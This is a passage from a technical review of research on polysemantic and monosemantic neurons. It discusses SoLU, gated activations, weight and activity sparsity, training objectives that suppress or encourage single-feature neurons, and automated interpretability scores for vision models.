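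To test whether the neurons were easier to interpret, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading roughly 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked it interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest responses.

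In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, but they don't know why the benefit shrank.

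The activation function may not account for all of the improvement, even in the smaller models. A 16-layer model with the extra layer normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

The SoLU models contained some very specific neurons. Three neurons responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them responded to it in English. These neurons detect more than the word's spelling, unlike many of the GPT-2 neurons that respond to both senses of "bank". Another neuron, in a one-layer model, responded to text encoded in base64, which looks like a random string of letters and digits. With only one layer, the researchers could read the neuron's effect on the output directly from its weights. It made random-looking strings more likely and common English words less likely, which is consistent with the neuron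 detecting base64.

### How mixed features got through

Layer normalisation undoes much of the suppression by subtracting the average of the layer's outputs and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose one input gives four neurons totals of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| Totals | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |
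| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

SoLU leaves a feature spread over two neurons much weaker than a feature on one neuron. Layer normalisation then rescales both to the same overall strength, so the next layer can use either.

SoLU divides every output in the layer by the same sum of exponentials, and layer normalisation then removes any factor that all the outputs share, so the suppression cancels out. The final result is the same as if each neuron had computed u × exp(u) separately, where u is its total input. This function still favors large inputs because it rises steeply, but the competition between neurons affects only the values that researchers record before layer normalisation, which are the ones the raters saw.

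Elhage and colleagues think their models contain two tiers of features. Some line up with neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Others are spread weakly over many neurons and have a large effect only when no feature of the first kind is active. To look for the second kind, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when describing parts of the body. Weak responses were much more likely to be unrelated to this label after layer normalisation than before it. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the result is what we would expect if features of the second kind were passing through at low strength.

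Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when layer normalisation restored them, which the team considers circumstantial evidence that the models need superposition. However, layer normalisation was originally added to make the models easier to train, and this may also have contributed to the recovery.

In a later note on the paper, the researchers said they had become more pessimistic about their ratings. A neuron's strong responses can have a single meaning even when its weaker ones don't, especially in a model designed to make strong responses cleaner. The ratings show that SoLU made the strongest responses easier to explain, at least in models with up to 40 layers, but not that it reduced the number of features each neuron responds to.

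### Activation functions in a task with known clusters

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, compared four activation functions on synthetic data, where they could calculate how much of a neuron's activity came from each kind of input. Each input was a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 clusters, and the first 25 numbers marked the cluster. In cluster 7, for example, the 7th number was close to 1 and the other 24 markers were close to 0. The correct output for that cluster was a function, such as a sine, of the 32nd number (7 + 25), plus a little noise. The network therefore had to identify an input's cluster and use the corresponding number. It had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, and its training data did not include cluster labels.

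The four activation functions were ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two signals, called the gate and the value, as in Llama and Qwen. Each signal has its own weights, but only the gate goes through an activation function.

Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialised if its weights were concentrated on the two numbers that matter for one cluster. To measure this, they divided the length of the neuron's weight vector along those two numbers by its total length, and required a result of at least 0.9. For a gated neuron, both sets of weights had to pass for the same cluster. They then scored each specialised neuron by how much of its activity came from its own cluster:

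M = E[h² | own cluster] / Σ E[h² | cluster], summed over all 25 clusters.

A neuron's activation energy for a cluster, E[h² | cluster], is the average of its squared output over inputs from that cluster. A neuron that responded only to its own cluster would have an M of 1, and one that responded equally to all 25 clusters would have an M of 0.04.

The table gives averages over three training runs. "Active" neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of a measure of importance to the network. The last column is the share of active neurons that were specialised and got more than half their energy from their own cluster, calculated by multiplying the second column by the fourth.

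| Activation function | Active neurons that were specialised | Mean M of specialised neurons | Specialised neurons with M above ½ | Active neurons meeting both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 0.654 | 65.7% | 10% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 0.442 | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 0.945 | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 0.665 | 71.8% | 41% |

Judging by M alone, ReLU does about as well as SwiGLU and much better than GELU. But M is averaged over specialised neurons only. A neuron with equal weights for two clusters would score 0.71 for specialisation, too low to be included, so M leaves out some of the neurons most likely to be polysemantic. ReLU has by far the lowest share in the last column. It has the most neurons of the kind counted there (about 400), but nearly all of its 4,096 neurons were active, compared with 250 to 400 in the gated networks.

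A neuron with specialised weights could still respond to more than one cluster. The 32nd number matters only for cluster 7, but it varies just as widely in every other cluster. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a weight of 1 on the 7th number (cluster 7's marker), a weight of 1 on the 32nd, and a bias of −1. All its weight is on cluster 7, so it is perfectly specialised. For an input from cluster 7, the marker cancels the bias, and the neuron is on about half the time. For an input from any other cluster, the neuron is on whenever the 32nd number is above about 1, or 16% of the time. These responses are weaker on average, but there are 24 other clusters, so M is only about 0.2. With a weight of 3 on the marker and a bias of −3, the neuron would almost never respond to the other clusters, and M would be about 0.98.

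A gated neuron can do this more easily because its gate can depend on the marker while its value depends on the other number. ReGLU's gate is exactly zero whenever its total is negative, so the neuron can be off for the other 24 clusters. SwiGLU's gate is smooth and passes a small signal when its total is negative, which probably explains its lower M. GELU also passes a small signal for negative totals, which may be why it scores lower than ReLU.

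The gated networks also needed less data to learn the task, so having less polysemantic neurons didn't make them perform worse. But the task suits specialised neurons unusually well, because every input belongs to exactly one cluster and there are over 160 neurons for each cluster. A language model has to represent many features at once, possibly with too few neurons, so we can't infer from these results whether switching from SwiGLU to ReGLU would make its neurons less polysemantic.

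### Forcing most weights to zero

A neuron can respond to many features only if its inputs carry them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to limit this by giving each neuron very few connections. The team, from OpenAI, trained language models similar to GPT-2 on Python code with the following changes:

1. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
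2. They started with all the weights and lowered the number they kept over roughly the first half of training. The sparsest models ended up with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.
3. They also limited activity, keeping only the strongest quarter of the activations at various points in the network.

If training keeps a neuron's weights sparse, the neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. This discourages the network from spreading a concept over many channels or using more neurons than the concept needs.

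To test the models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so these connections were important to it.

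The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

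Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The circuit helped them predict behavior outside the examples used to find it.

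These results are indirect evidence about polysemanticity, because Gao and colleagues mainly measured circuit size, and a small circuit can contain neurons that also have unrelated functions. They checked some units in the string-closing circuit against the whole range of training text and found that some, but not all, of those units had a single meaning. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They didn't report what share of neurons was polysemantic.

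A neuron with few connections can still be polysemantic. The neuron that responds to whiskers and radiator grilles needs only two input weights. Even a neuron with one input can be polysemantic if that input carries a mixture of features.

### What weight sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and run little faster when zeros are scattered at random among them. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

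For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but increased the loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. Training on more text reduced the loss but generally made the circuits larger. In Jermyn and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, longer training produced more monosemantic neurons. The two studies measured different things, so a network might gain monosemantic neurons while its circuits grow. Longer training may therefore not always make a network easier to interpret.

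Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of the dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to put a single quotation mark at the end of a string that had opened with a double one. This method could make it unnecessary to replace dense models with sparse ones, but the researchers call the results preliminary.

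### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the weights that remain nonzero after this training each have one clear purpose. They set a sample of weights to zero, one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model then wrote up to 100 short rules, as computer code, for when the weight mattered. One rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

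To score a rule, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss from 3.00 to 3.10. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 3.01, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 3.09, the other places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9 here. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. In the strictest version of the test, the rule also had to do reliably well across ten new samples of text.

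| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | On one new sample | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match these figures.

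The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. Weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to pass the strictest test as weights in the other. Weights in sparse models also tend to have larger effects, which are easier to measure, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still did better in comparisons of weights with effects of similar size. The true rates may be higher for all the models, because the rules could describe only a few neighbouring tokens, not an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

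A neuron can have interpretable weights without being monosemantic. In the whisker-and-grille neuron, the whisker weight and the grille weight would each have a simple rule, even though the neuron responds to both whiskers and grilles. A neuron with one meaning can also have weights with different rules. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, which is one meaning if we count numbers as one feature, but its nine input weights have separate rules for one-digit numbers, two-digit numbers and so on.

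The study's most complicated example is a neuron for speech verbs, such as "said", in Drori's sparse model. Its weights have five roles. Some activate it for speech verbs, others suppress it for mental verbs, such as "thought", or modal verbs, such as "could", and the rest act as gates for punctuation or particular tokens. Five roles don't necessarily mean five features, because a weight that suppresses the neuron for "thought" makes it respond more selectively to speech. To find out whether the neuron is polysemantic, a researcher would have to check whether any of the gates make it respond to text unrelated to speaking.

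### Limiting how many neurons are active

A network's activity can also be sparse, with few neurons active for any one token. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used this kind of sparsity to make language models run more efficiently, rather than to make them easier to interpret. They used gated neurons with a ReLU on the gate and added an L1 penalty on the neurons' outputs.

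One of their models had 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons in each MLP. Without the penalty, an average of 911 neurons (16%) were on for each token. With the penalty they recommend, the average fell below 30 (about 0.5%), while accuracy on seven tasks hardly changed (46.4% to 46.2%). With the strongest penalty, an average of fewer than one neuron was on for each token, and the model performed worse.

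Unlike weight sparsity, activity sparsity saved computation. With software designed to skip the inactive neurons, a model with 2 billion parameters processed text 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster. If activity sparsity also made neurons less polysemantic, it would do so with far less computation than removing weights.

Cetin and colleagues mainly report counts of active neurons, accuracy and speed. We can't tell from these whether sparsity makes neurons less polysemantic. A neuron that is active for 0.5% of tokens might respond to one feature that appears in 0.5% of tokens, or to five unrelated features that each appear in 0.1%.

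The number of dead neurons, which never switch on for any input, also matters. Suppose 28 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer are on for the average token. If every neuron is in use, each is on for about 0.5% of tokens on average. If 80% are dead, the remaining 1,126 are each on for about 2.5% of tokens on average. The layer would be equally sparse by Cetin and colleagues' count, but its working neurons would also have to represent whatever the dead ones used to. The penalty could then leave each working neuron with more features than before.

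Dead neurons are a known problem with both kinds of sparsity. Cetin and colleagues report preliminary evidence that very sparse models perform better when training includes steps to prevent dead neurons. Gao and colleagues say their training method leaves many neurons dead, even though it tries to keep at least four nonzero weights on each. They suspect that this safeguard sometimes keeps useless neurons alive, which could make a random sample of neurons look less monosemantic.

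Gao and colleagues also varied activation sparsity in their weight-sparse models. A moderate limit on activations improved the balance between loss and circuit size, but a stricter limit worsened it. They found that with sparse weights, more neurons could be active at once before their features became polysemantic. Combining the two constraints may therefore work better than a very strict limit on activations alone.

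An L1 penalty can also create polysemantic neurons. In Lecomte and colleagues' small network, it caused features with opposite signs to share a neuron. The same could happen in Cetin and colleagues' models, because only the gate has a ReLU and the neurons can still output negative numbers. Anyone looking for polysemantic neurons in these models should therefore examine the strongest negative outputs as well as the strongest positive ones.

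## Training objectives that reward or suppress single-feature neurons

Researchers disagree about whether monosemantic neurons help or hurt a network's performance, and some have tested this by changing the training objective. One team reported better results after discouraging monosemantic neurons, while others reported better results after encouraging them. But these teams measured different things under the name "monosemantic", so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

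### Suppressing neurons with rare, strong responses

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, suggest that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Their evidence is that, in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, switching off a neuron for French text raised the loss on that text less in the larger models. But larger models might have more monosemantic neurons for French, so that switching off any one of them has less effect on the loss.

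To test their idea, they needed to detect monosemantic neurons during training, without a list of features. They gave each neuron a score for each input:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z is the neuron's output for the current input, and z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its earlier outputs. If a neuron's earlier outputs have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and it outputs 7 for a picture of a cat, its score is (7 − 1)²/4 = 9.

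In the basic version, they picked the neuron with the highest score in each batch of inputs and changed how it learned:

1. They passed the neuron's mean to the next layer instead of its real output, so the next layer received 1 instead of 7. Later layers then had to learn to recognise the cat from other neurons.
2. Training would normally try to raise this value back towards 7, because the real output had helped the network.
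3. They reversed the sign of that adjustment, so the neuron's real output for the cat fell, say from 7 to 6.

Without the reversal, the neuron's output would rise to 8. Replacing it with a constant would leave it at 7, because no correction would reach the neuron.

They applied the method while fine-tuning BERT on the GLUE language tests, three sizes of the image classifier Swin on ImageNet, and a network that predicts rainfall from radar images.

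| Network and measure | Ordinary training | With suppression | With suppression, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average GLUE score | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin, 28 million parameters, accuracy | 80.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin, 50 million parameters, accuracy | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Swin, 88 million parameters, accuracy | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Rainfall network, squared error (lower is better) | 309.96 | 309.94 | 298.16 |

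The team reports that the improvements are statistically significant, but most are very small. On GLUE, two of the nine scores account for over three quarters of the basic version's gain, and one score fell. The largest improvement in the table, on rainfall, appeared only after tuning. The team reports tuned results only for its own method.

The method also resembles targeted dropout, which could improve a network for reasons unrelated to monosemanticity. The version that replaces the output with a constant helps test this. It left the GLUE average at 79.6, so the reversed adjustment seems to matter on those tests. On the two smaller image classifiers, the constant version did nearly as well as the full method.

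A more basic problem is that φ measures how unusual a neuron's output is, not how many features cause it. Suppose two neurons each output 1 when any of their features is present and 0 otherwise. The first responds to one feature that appears in 10% of inputs, and it scores 9 when active. The second responds to two unrelated features that each appear in 1% of inputs, and never together. It scores 49 when active, so the method would suppress it first even though it is the polysemantic one.

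Wang, Di and their co-authors checked that the method lowers φ. In the largest image classifier, one training step lowered φ by 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. They attribute the small effect to a low learning rate. The check doesn't show how many features the neurons responded to by the end of training.

### Decorrelation during preference training

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue that monosemanticity should be encouraged. They first questioned whether larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons. As a proxy for a neuron's monosemanticity, they multiplied the length of its input weight vector by its bias. By this measure, GPT-2's two largest versions were more monosemantic than its medium version, while the still larger GPT-Neo was less monosemantic than all three. Pythia models showed no consistent trend with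 size.

This measure is doubtful because it takes a more negative product as a sign of more features per neuron, but in Jermyn and colleagues' small networks, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases.

Yan and colleagues then turned to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They added a second term to the loss:

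L = ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

Each row of z is a layer's activity for one input, scaled to length 1, so each entry of zzᵀ is the similarity between two inputs' activity. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term is zero when the similarity between every two different inputs' activity is zero. It was multiplied by 0.0001 and applied to one layer.

The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-3.5 judged to meet the criteria for each task. The second results column shows DPO with an L1 penalty on activity, for comparison.

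| Model | Task | DPO | DPO with L1 | DPO with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | Toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| | Reframing negative thoughts | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | Toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| | Reframing negative thoughts | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| | Sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
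| | Reframing negative thoughts | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

Decorrelation beat plain DPO in all nine comparisons, often by a wide margin, but the scores depend heavily on the instructions given to GPT-3.5. On the toxicity task, a valid response had to continue the given text without hedging too much, so a model could lose points for answering "sorry, I can't". The results were also very sensitive to which layer received the extra term.

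It is unclear whether monosemantic neurons caused the improvement, because the extra term depends only on how similar the layer's outputs are for different inputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their outputs are (1, 0) for a text about dogs and (0, 1) for a text about planes. The similarity is zero, and each neuron responds to one subject. If we rotate both patterns by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both subjects, but the similarity is still zero, so the extra term is the same as before.

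Yan and colleagues also show that, after this training, some units in the last layer correspond to related words, such as "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". But they don't show the same units after plain DPO, so we can't tell whether decorrelation caused this. They explain the better scores by saying that DPO overfits when it has few examples, and that decorrelation makes the model learn more varied features. More varied features would help whether or not they lined up with neurons.

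### Why forbidding negative values ties features to axes

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the rotation problem directly. Contrastive learning trains an image network without labels. Each picture is altered in two ways, such as by cropping, and the network learns to produce similar outputs for copies of the same picture and dissimilar outputs for different pictures.

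The loss depends only on dot products between output vectors, so rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. The team proves that any such objective has this symmetry, which would include Yan and colleagues' extra term taken by itself. An ordinary contrastive loss therefore doesn't push the network to line up its features with its final outputs.

Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) applies a ReLU to the final outputs so that none can be negative. This rules out the rotated pattern in the example, because it contains −0.71. The dot product of two pictures' outputs is the sum of the products for each unit, and these products can't cancel because none is negative. The sum is zero only if, for every unit, at least one of the two pictures has an output of zero. Pushing unrelated pictures apart therefore trains the network to use different units for them.

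Wang, Zhang and their co-authors prove that under ideal conditions each unit ends up representing one hidden class of pictures. The proof assumes that both copies of a picture come from the same hidden class and that every class has at least one picture that belongs to no other class. It doesn't cover layers with fewer units than classes.

About 90% of NCL's outputs were zero for any given picture, while almost none were zero with ordinary contrastive learning. The team trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen outputs. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the classifier was right 68.9% of the time with NCL and 66.8% with ordinary contrastive learning.

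Keeping only a random quarter of the 2,048 units lowered NCL's accuracy to 64.3%, but the ordinary network's only to 66.2%. Keeping the quarter with the highest average activity instead preserved NCL's full accuracy. The ordinary network spreads information over many units, so a random sample contains most of it. NCL concentrates information in particular units, which makes it easier to choose which ones to keep but makes random deletion riskier.

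These units are the network's final outputs, and in the ordinary network they have no activation function. The comparison shows that giving a layer a privileged basis can make its units easier to interpret. It doesn't show whether hidden-layer neurons became less polysemantic.

### Noisy labels, noisy pictures and few examples

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used NCL to test whether monosemantic features make a classifier more reliable when its data are poor. They compared an ordinary contrastive network, the same kind of network with an SAE added after training, and a network trained with NCL. They replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones, then trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen outputs.

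| Wrong labels | Ordinary network | With an SAE added | Trained with NCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

These are accuracies on ImageNet-100. A classifier can still learn something when 90% of labels are wrong, because the wrong labels are spread over 99 classes, so the correct label is about 11 times as common as any single wrong label.

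With correct labels, all three did about equally well, but the advantage of NCL and the SAE grew as the labels got worse. Both also did better than the ordinary network when the researchers added noise to the test pictures or changed the pictures' style, and their advantage grew with the noise. So monosemantic features seem to help mainly when the data are poor.

The researchers also fine-tuned whole networks, with and without a constraint forbidding negative values. When trained on only 10% of the training pictures, the constrained network was less accurate than the unconstrained one on those pictures but 3.9 points more accurate on new ones. With noisy labels, its advantage reached 11.9 points. This suggests that the constraint reduces overfitting.

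Zhang and colleagues tried a similar idea on Llama 2 7B. They started from LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a language model with limited computing resources, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each layer's output. They added ReLUs to this correction and called the new method MonoLoRA. When they fine-tuned the model to judge whether film reviews were positive, its accuracy was 94.8% with MonoLoRA and 92.8% with ordinary LoRA. Its score for harmful responses, where lower is better, was 3.5 with MonoLoRA and 7.9 with LoRA. When they fine-tuned it to follow instructions, the harm scores were nearly equal, at 6.0 and 6.1.

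MonoLoRA is weak evidence about monosemantic neurons, because the researchers measured only how many of the correction's values were zero. The ReLUs also prevent the correction from subtracting from a layer's output. MonoLoRA may preserve more of the model's earlier safety training simply because it restricts how the model can change.

Zhang and colleagues analysed a toy problem to explain the results on noisy labels. A classifier receives one number and predicts which of two features, x₁ or x₂, is larger. The number is x₁ in the monosemantic case and x₁ − x₂ in the polysemantic case. They prove that wrong labels reduce their measure of separability faster in the polysemantic case, and that it is lower there than in the monosemantic case when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong.

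This proof doesn't show that the monosemantic number is better for classification. The difference x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when x₁ is larger, so a classifier given the difference and enough examples can learn the perfect rule, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With x₁ alone, it could be right only about three quarters of the time in the paper's setup. The paper's measure also divides the gap between the two classes by the product of their standard deviations, so doubling every output would halve the measure even though the classes would be exactly as easy to separate.

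### Training the network differently or adding a layer

Unlike NCL, which changes how the network learns, an SAE leaves the original neurons unchanged, so the SAE results show how much of the benefit is available without changing training.

On ImageNet-100 with 90% wrong labels, the SAE raised accuracy by 11.5 points and NCL raised it by 13.7, so most of the gain was possible without changing the network's training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the SAE added 3.4 points and NCL added 9.2, so changing the training mattered more. Both methods produce outputs that are mostly zero, and this sparsity might help a classifier ignore wrong labels even if the units weren't monosemantic.

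Studies of added layers also partly explain the belief that monosemanticity hurts performance. Bağcı and colleagues found that existing methods of this kind lowered DINOv2's accuracy by up to seven points. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that when features occur together, a monosemantic SAE unavoidably loses some efficiency or accuracy. For example, if grass and cows usually appear in the same pictures, an SAE can represent both with one entry, which is efficient but polysemantic. A monosemantic SAE needs a separate entry for each, so it has to use more entries or reconstruct the activity less accurately.

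But this drop in performance comes from rewriting a finished network's activity, and a network trained to have monosemantic neurons wouldn't necessarily perform worse. Jermyn and colleagues trained small networks that reached almost the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.

### Whether the results contradict each other

Each side's evidence depends on what it counts as monosemantic.

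| Study | What raises the score | A case that the score gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Di and colleagues | An output far from the neuron's usual value | A neuron for two rare, unrelated features scores high |
| Yan and colleagues | Less similar activity for different inputs | Neurons that all respond to the same two subjects can score perfectly |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | A larger share of the pictures that activate a unit come from one class | A unit that detects only blue sky scores low |

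One network could satisfy the first two objectives together. In the rotated example, the texts about dogs and planes produce completely different activity, as Yan and colleagues want. Yet neither neuron responds unusually strongly to one subject, which is the goal of the suppression method.

NCL produces units that are usually zero and occasionally high, which the suppression method discourages, but the two sets of results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues found no advantage for NCL on ImageNet-100 when the labels were correct, and the suppression method improved accuracy on the full ImageNet by at most 0.3 points. The large gains for NCL came from noisy labels and small datasets, which the suppression experiments didn't test.

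The third definition also favours NCL in classification tests. A unit scores high if most of the pictures that activate it belong to one class, and the classifier must identify those same classes. Zhang and colleagues found that correctly classified pictures tended to activate higher-scoring units, as we would expect if knowing that such a unit is active nearly identifies the class. A network with separate units for fur, sky and wheels could be equally monosemantic but would not have this advantage.

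### What later studies found

The dispute is still unresolved in 2026. Wang, Di and their co-authors had expected their method for suppressing single-feature neurons to help more in pretraining than in fine-tuning, and a small test on rainfall supported this. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) moved from fine-tuning to pretraining and to models about 30 times larger. It describes the earlier method as ineffective for pretraining and replaces it with a penalty added to the loss.

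*Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) repeated the comparison between NCL and ordinary contrastive learning. This repetition is valuable because Yifei Wang co-wrote all three earlier papers that favour monosemanticity, but not this one. NCL was 1.3 points more accurate on ImageNet-100 and about 1 point more accurate on CIFAR-100, but no better on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. NCL's interpretability therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, although the gain is small.

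Their results also reveal a flaw in how researchers score monosemanticity by class. Any unit that is active on every picture from 100 equally common classes must score 1%, however strongly it prefers one class. The ordinary network's units were non-zero for every ImageNet-100 picture, so they scored exactly 1%. The gap between that score and NCL's 14.93% therefore mostly reflects whether units can output zero.

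Cui and colleagues think NCL's score is low because different pictures share backgrounds. Two crops of the same bird picture should both activate a unit for blue sky, but training also pushes the bird's outputs away from those of a plane with the same sky behind it, so the sky unit gets opposing corrections. They added a gate that learns to switch off units for such common features, which raised the score to 36.14% and accuracy from 69.6% to 70.4%. A second way of training the gate lowered the score to 11.66%, so the improvement depends on how the gate is trained.

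A unit that responds only to sky is monosemantic, yet switching it off raises the average score. A higher score can therefore mean that the network doesn't use features shared between classes, rather than that fewer of its units respond to several unrelated things.

*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested a different change to training, using vision transformers on ImageNet-100. The change concentrated circuits but didn't make neurons more monosemantic. The paper warns that its score also relies on ImageNet classes, which may be too coarse to detect neurons for textures or parts of objects. It recommends repeating the test with a score based on image similarity, like the one by Pach and colleagues, which would credit a neuron for fur even if the fur belonged to many kinds of animal.

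## Comparisons of released models by training objective and size

To find out what one part of training does, a researcher has to change it and keep everything else the same. That is expensive with large networks, so researchers often compare released models instead. These comparisons can show whether training regimes used in practice produce units that are easier or harder to understand, but they usually can't show which part of the regime is responsible. For example, CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, whereas an ordinary classifier learns to predict labels, but a typical CLIP model has also seen hundreds of times as many pictures. If people find CLIP's units harder to understand, the reason could be the objective or the data.

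### Nine image models

A larger model has more units, so fewer of its features should have to share a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether individual units are easier to understand in larger models. They compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Three were versions of ResNet-50: one trained on about a million ImageNet pictures, one trained in the style of CLIP on 400 million pictures, and one trained adversarially.

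Online workers saw the pictures that activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. Colin and colleagues later used a similar test to compare neurons with dictionary directions.

People were right about 80% of the time for every model, and few of the differences between models were significant. Neither more parameters nor more training images improved accuracy. People were less accurate on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest.

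People can also do well on polysemantic units, so a score of 80% doesn't show that most units have one meaning. The new pictures were also the easiest possible, taken from the very top and bottom of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme pictures for two of the models, starting with the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply. Units that people had understood well with the easiest pictures were not reliably understood with the harder ones. Polysemantic units with a weaker second meaning would produce this result, but so would monosemantic units whose weaker responses are harder to recognise.

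In the version of the test that used synthetic pictures instead of photographs as examples, people did much better on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. The difference may come more from the pictures than from the units. An algorithm that adjusts pixels to activate a unit in an ordinary network tends to produce the kind of noisy pattern that adversarial attacks exploit, and a network trained to resist such patterns gives cleaner pictures. Photographs still helped people more than synthetic pictures did for every model tested with both.

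### An automatic score for 835 models

Repeating this experiment on hundreds of models would cost over a billion dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the workers with DreamSim, a network trained to judge how similar two pictures look to people. For each new picture q, they calculate

d(q) = average similarity to the most activating examples − average similarity to the least activating examples.

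If q₁ is the new picture that activates the unit strongly and q₂ the one that activates it weakly, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = sigmoid((d(q₁) − d(q₂)) / 0.16).

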